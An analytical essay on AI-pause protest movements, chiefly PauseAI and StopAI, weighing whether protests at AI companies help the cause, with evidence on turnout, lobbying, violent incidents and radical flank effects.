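StopAI's announcement in October 2024 promised that its blockades would be peaceful, and Ellen wrote that the group refused to work with anyone who planned otherwise. StopAI's interim leader, Matthew Hall, again called it "a nonviolent activist group" in KALW's *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* (2025), by which time the group had to explain the conduct of one of its founders.

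StopAI had invited reporters to hear Kirchner and his co-defendants speak outside the courthouse on the morning of 21 November 2025. That day, according to the technology blog Techdirt, callers told police that he had threatened to go to OpenAI's offices and "murder people", and police warned that he might be armed. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. The next day, StopAI posted that Kirchner had assaulted a member and that, because of his statements, the group feared he might get a weapon and use it against AI companies' employees, but that it still cared about him. Kirchner posted that he was no longer associated with StopAI.

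The accounts of the threat and the assault are allegations, and no court is known to have ruled on either. The judge issued the warrant because Kirchner had missed his hearing in the blockade case. At the opening of her trial, Kaufmyn turned to the livestream camera and asked Kirchner to get in touch.

On 10 April 2026 an attacker tried to firebomb Altman's home in San Francisco. An hour later, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in with a chair. He had a manifesto warning that AI would cause human extinction, according to Fortune's *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent* (2026). Police arrested two other people that Sunday after someone fired a gun near the home, but it was unclear whether Altman was the target.

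PauseAI and StopAI both condemned the firebombing and said that Moreno-Gama had never been a member. But Goldman reported that he had been active on PauseAI's Discord, an online chat server. His connection to PauseAI was much weaker than Kirchner's to StopAI. A group can vet its volunteers much more easily than it can find out what a stranger in a chat room intends to do.

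## Does targeting companies help or distract?

Many objections to protesting at AI companies come from people who share the protesters' fears. Some think the protests put pressure on firms that can't deliver a pause. Others think the protests make the cause look bad or drive away allies inside the companies. Most of these arguments date from 2023, when there was hardly any evidence on either side.

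### If no company can stop alone

PauseAI says that no company can stop first without losing too much, so it seems pointless to ask one to. The usual reply is that the protests are aimed at voters rather than the companies. PauseAI UK makes less use of this argument than it could. Miller writes that persuading more of the public isn't what the group does best, since other organisations already spend a lot on it and much of the persuasion will come from AI progress itself. He wants to organise people who are already worried, so he has less reason to choose a protest site for the press coverage it would attract.

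A better reply is that companies can do some useful things on their own. Google DeepMind could name its outside testers without falling behind OpenAI, and the campaign to make it do so also helped PauseAI UK in Parliament. Iqbal Mohamed signed PauseAI UK's letter to Google DeepMind and has since tabled one of the group's amendments to the cybersecurity bill.

PauseAI also found a version of its main demand that a company could meet. On 28 February 2026, PauseAI UK marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta with Pull the Plug, a new group that wants citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops. PauseAI asked the heads of the leading companies to say publicly that they would support a pause in principle, on condition that every other developer paused at the same time and independent auditors checked (PauseAI, 2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already told a reporter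 that he would, so PauseAI counted him as the first of three.

A company gives up little by making a conditional promise, because the promise takes effect only after governments have arranged everything else. The promise could still be useful to a politician if the company's lobbyists were saying that a pause was unthinkable. But there is no sign that protests changed Hassabis's mind.

Later protests at AI companies, in 2026, addressed government more directly. On 20 October about two dozen people rallied outside OpenAI's San Francisco office, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026). They wanted a freeze on AI development so that the public and Congress could set rules. The rally was part of a walkout across 50 American cities and campuses, organised by Irreplaceable, a non-profit that climate activists, civil rights leaders and trade unions had launched in August.

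In late November Elliot Callender, who is 22, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic. Callender listed eight conditions and promised to stop if Anthropic met any one of them, according to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026). Davis (2026), in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*, reports that one demand was for Anthropic to stop working on AI that improves itself, and another was for it to put at least 80 per cent of its "cash and revenue into lobbying for a treaty". The lobbying demand fits PauseAI's theory unusually well, since it asks a company to press governments for a treaty. But Anthropic had just sold shares to the public, and its new shareholders were unlikely to let it give up four-fifths of its revenue.

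Other protesters targeted governments instead of companies. L'Agenda Militant Indépendant's *Grande marche à Paris pour un traité sur l’IA* announced a march on 14 November from the American embassy to the Chinese one, with PauseAI's French chapter among the organisers. The organisers wanted Donald Trump and Xi Jinping to agree to end the AI race when they met in China that month.

### What happened with genetically modified food

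European campaigners against genetically modified (GM) food pressured both companies and governments in the late 1990s, and won. Friends of the Earth leafleted supermarkets and sought press coverage. Iceland, a British chain, dropped GM ingredients in March 1998, and other large European retailers followed in spring 1999. That June, several governments refused to approve any new GM crops, which began a moratorium across the European Union.

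The supermarkets helped by showing politicians what shoppers wanted. They probably weren't decisive, because several countries had already banned approved crops in 1997, and the campaigners had allies in government, especially in Green parties. Public opposition to GM food was also rising quickly, from 46 to 65 per cent in France and from 33 to 51 per cent in Britain between 1996 and 1999. Mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep had frightened people about food and biotechnology, although neither had anything to do with GM crops.

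A supermarket could stop selling GM food with little disruption, whereas Monsanto, which developed GM crops, would have lost a large part of its business by doing the same. OpenAI is in Monsanto's position. Customers also have less power over it, because many use its products for free and investors will fund it through years of losses. The nearest equivalents to the supermarkets are probably businesses that buy AI services, and PauseAI has hardly targeted them.

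The campaign is more encouraging about small protests. Activists won wide coverage by occupying Monsanto's offices dressed as superheroes, apparently without needing crowds of tens of thousands. They also had a villain, which they called "Monsatan". But PauseAI's early placards gave a probability of extinction, and people in the movement often blamed a race that nobody in particular had started. Protesting at a company's office has the advantage that accusing the company of breaking its word gives people someone to be angry with.

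GM crops differ from AI in two large ways. European governments could keep the crops out without a treaty, and they didn't think doing so meant giving up military power. The campaign also shows only that protesters can win, not that their demands were right, since most plant scientists think the crops are safe and the restrictions were a mistake.

### Access to the companies and their staff

Researchers who test AI models need access from the companies, and many people who worry about AI hope to work at one, so both groups may fear upsetting the companies. Elmore discussed this fear in 2023 with Miles, who makes videos about AI risk, in *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*, arranged by the LessWrong user jacobjacob. She thought the biggest obstacle to advocacy was people's fear for their job prospects if the companies disliked the protests, but she had no idea how justified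 it was. Miles called it "straightforward cowardice", though he could see a case for biding one's time to keep access.

Elmore has argued that outside pressure strengthens the people inside. A company can refuse an evaluator more easily when nobody is watching than when voters are demanding tests. Her model is the animal welfare movement, where the Humane League campaigns against the meat producer Tyson Foods while the Good Food Institute praises Tyson for investing in meat substitutes. The comparison is imperfect because AI companies employ many people who fear AI, while few animal campaigners want to work at Tyson.

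Elmore considers this closeness itself a problem. Most people wouldn't expect someone who thought a technology might kill everyone to help build it, so they may conclude that the danger is exaggerated or that the warnings serve the company.

The limited evidence gives little support to the fear of losing access. Google DeepMind gave the AI Security Institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro a few months after PauseAI's protest and letter. But the institute is part of the government, and a company might find it easier to punish a small non-profit.

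The risk of alienating staff is more serious, because they can do things outsiders can't. In 2018 about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google decided not to renew the contract. This kind of influence gave Elmore good reason to speak to OpenAI's employees as they left work. It also made her error about OpenAI's charter damaging, since they were the people most likely to notice it.

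### Simple slogans and mixed crowds

Miles went to Elmore's protest at Meta in 2023 with a sign that said "Careful Now", because it was the only short slogan he could think of that he fully believed. He told her that it felt almost dishonest to shout for a policy when he saw at least a 20 per cent chance that it would make things worse. Elmore answered that people don't take a slogan as a detailed plan. When they hear "Pause AI", she said, they learn that AI is dangerous and that something can be done about it.

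Elmore is right that a slogan can be vague without being false, but a simple message can still cause problems. When she objected to Meta's release of model weights, someone on Twitter accused her of implying that foreign companies couldn't build equally good models. A reader of the dialogue thought simpler messages would lose the support of engineers, and that a public with only a rough idea of the problem would accept empty gestures from politicians. Miles still wanted somebody to protest, though he didn't want to do it himself.

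Elmore's greatest worry about advocacy was that AI would become a partisan issue. Her nightmare was that Trump would call for a pause and his opponents would then reject the idea. PauseAI UK tries to avoid partisanship by keeping to one subject and using politically neutral language.

PauseAI gains numbers from allies with other causes, but these alliances may lead a conservative politician to see AI as one more cause of the left. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* describes illustrators at the February march who feared for their work, people worried about data centres' water use, and a speaker who talked mainly about corporate power. One of Pull the Plug's founders had also co-founded Extinction Rebellion, the climate group known for blocking roads. The two groups led hundreds of people to Downing Street on 5 December, according to *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing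 Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026).

### Are the protests doubling every seven months?

PauseAI responds to complaints about small crowds by saying that its protests are growing. Miller wrote in 2026 that attendance at PauseAI UK's protests had doubled roughly every seven months. A critic, who wanted the group to keep its funding, replied that Pull the Plug had brought about half of the 300 people at the February protest. By his count, the four main protests since November 2023 had drawn 20, 20, 40 and 150 people who wanted a pause, which didn't look like steady doubling.

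The correction makes less difference than it seems to. Growth from 20 to 300 people in 27 months means doubling every 6.9 months, almost exactly what Miller claimed. If the final number was 150, the doubling time was 9.3 months, which is still fast.

The critic's figures for the protest at Google DeepMind in June 2025 are inconsistent. He first puts turnout at about 75, then uses 40 in his summary. *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI* gives about 60 for what appears to be the same protest, and Transformer remembers "a few dozen". The choice changes the most recent growth rate a good deal:

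| Turnout in June 2025 | Source | Doubling time to reach 150 in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | The critic's summary | About 4 months |
| 60 | *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI* | About 6 months |
| 75 | The critic's list of protests | About 8 months |

Miller broadly accepted the criticism and said nobody should take seven months as a precise figure. He thought 150 was a little low, because PauseAI had more sign-ups than Pull the Plug and many people came for both. He also left a poorly attended protest in February 2025 out of the trend, saying he had been too busy to put much work into it. That is probably true, but it means turnout depends partly on how much work Miller puts into a protest.

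PauseAI held its next large rally on 21 November 2026. Mills reports that around 1,000 people came and that PauseAI called it its largest yet. Doubling every seven months from 300 would have produced about 720 people, so the rally was larger than that trend predicts if the attendance figure is right. The figure may be PauseAI's own estimate. Mills also doesn't say where the rally took place, so it may not belong in a series of London protests.

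### Could a march win a pause?

Miller's most hopeful scenario begins with an AI disaster that falls short of extinction. A million people then march on Westminster, and the prime minister agrees to open negotiations for a global pause. The critic calculated that steady doubling would bring only about 10,000 people by early 2029, so the disaster would have to multiply the crowd a hundredfold. He gave the trend a 0.5 chance of continuing, such a disaster a 0.1 chance, and the government a 0.1 chance of acting on the march:

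0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005, or 0.5 per cent

All three numbers are guesses. Miller put the chance of the disaster at 0.3, and objected that a government would be much more likely to act after such a disaster. He called that likelihood "fairly high" but gave no number. If it were 0.5, the result would be 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 7.5 per cent, fifteen times the earlier figure. Neither calculation accounts for people marching without PauseAI, or for the United States and China ignoring a British proposal.

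*Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that in September 2026 tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign within days of news that AI agents had hacked companies and a widely reported warning of a 10 per cent chance of extinction by 2030. Miller told Foot that only he and the organiser had come to the group's first protest in 2023. The surge gives some support to his view that AI itself does the most to draw people to the movement, and PauseAI was already in place to sign them up.

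Far fewer people attended the November rally than signed up online. Even if everyone there had joined in September, they would be at most about one in twenty of the new supporters. The crowd was only about three times as large as in February, while the scenario requires it to grow a hundredfold. Signing up online is evidently much easier than marching, though a disaster that killed people might have a very different effect from news about hacking.

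### Would lobbying do more?

ControlAI, a British non-profit, shares PauseAI's fear of superintelligence but holds no demonstrations. Its staff brief politicians and ask them to support a public call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. More than 100 British parliamentarians had supported the call by December 2025. PauseAI UK, by contrast, only asked Google DeepMind to keep a promise, in a letter with 63 signatories. ControlAI therefore won more support for a harder demand, and it addressed that demand to the government, which is the right target under PauseAI's own theory.

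This is the best evidence that protests are a distraction, though a signature commits a politician to very little. It is also hard to say which group achieved more for its money without comparing their budgets. PauseAI UK's own lobbying has had mixed results. Three MPs used its notes in their speeches in the Westminster Hall debate, but only two MPs, one member of the Lords and four or five staff came to its screening in Parliament of a documentary about Californian AI legislation.

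*Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, an attendee's account of a PauseAI conference, also favours lobbying. The attendee thought meetings went especially well when people with technical and policy knowledge attended together. The protest was good for solidarity but attracted little outside attention. If that is typical, protests help mainly by keeping volunteers committed enough to lobby, which still matters to a group that depends on them.

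The British government's language changed in late 2026, but so many people were pressing it that it is hard to credit any one group. More than 70 parliamentarians urged Andy Burnham, the prime minister, to support international safeguards on superintelligence, according to IBTimes UK's *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI* (2026). Three days later, on the day PauseAI UK protested at Downing Street, his deputy Louise Haigh said ministers should "heed the warnings" of people developing the technology. She was referring to insiders rather than protesters. By 1 December Burnham was calling for global safeguards, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026).

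### Do radical groups help moderate ones?

StopAI's blockades could make PauseAI look reasonable by comparison, or make people think that everyone who worries about AI is dangerous. Sociologists call either result a radical flank effect.

In 2022, Brent Simpson and colleagues tested whether a radical group affects support for a moderate group in the same movement. They ran two online experiments, one on animal rights and one on climate change, with a total of 2,772 participants, who read about a moderate group and a second group. When the second group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, participants saw the moderate group as less extreme and supported it more. Radical aims alone didn't have this effect. If the result carries over to AI, StopAI's willingness to break the law would help PauseAI more than StopAI's demand for a permanent ban would.

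Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, found something similar outside the laboratory. It surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil, a climate group, disrupted the M25 motorway around London in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent, and increased awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with increased support for Friends of the Earth. The rise of 2.6 percentage points is small, and other events that month could have contributed to it.

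There are good reasons to expect less from StopAI than from Just Stop Oil. Most people in Britain had heard of climate change and climate campaigners long before Just Stop Oil blocked a road, but only one news outlet came to the opening of StopAI's trial. People also have to be able to tell StopAI from PauseAI. StopAI's founders came from PauseAI circles, the names are similar, and reporters often cover the two together, so some of the blame for a blockade may fall on PauseAI.

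Violence is a greater danger. Researchers generally find that violent protest wins less support than peaceful protest, partly because it drives away potential recruits. The alleged threats against OpenAI's staff and the firebombing of Altman's home could therefore hurt PauseAI, even though it condemned the attack. Neither the experiments nor the British survey covered an attack on a person's home.

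Peaceful law-breaking is likely to continue. Police arrested demonstrators at Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November 2026, the day the company went public (Pho 2026, *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*). Two weeks later, when Callender was on the tenth day without food, *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho 2026) described a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates think the danger is and how open they are to drastic measures.
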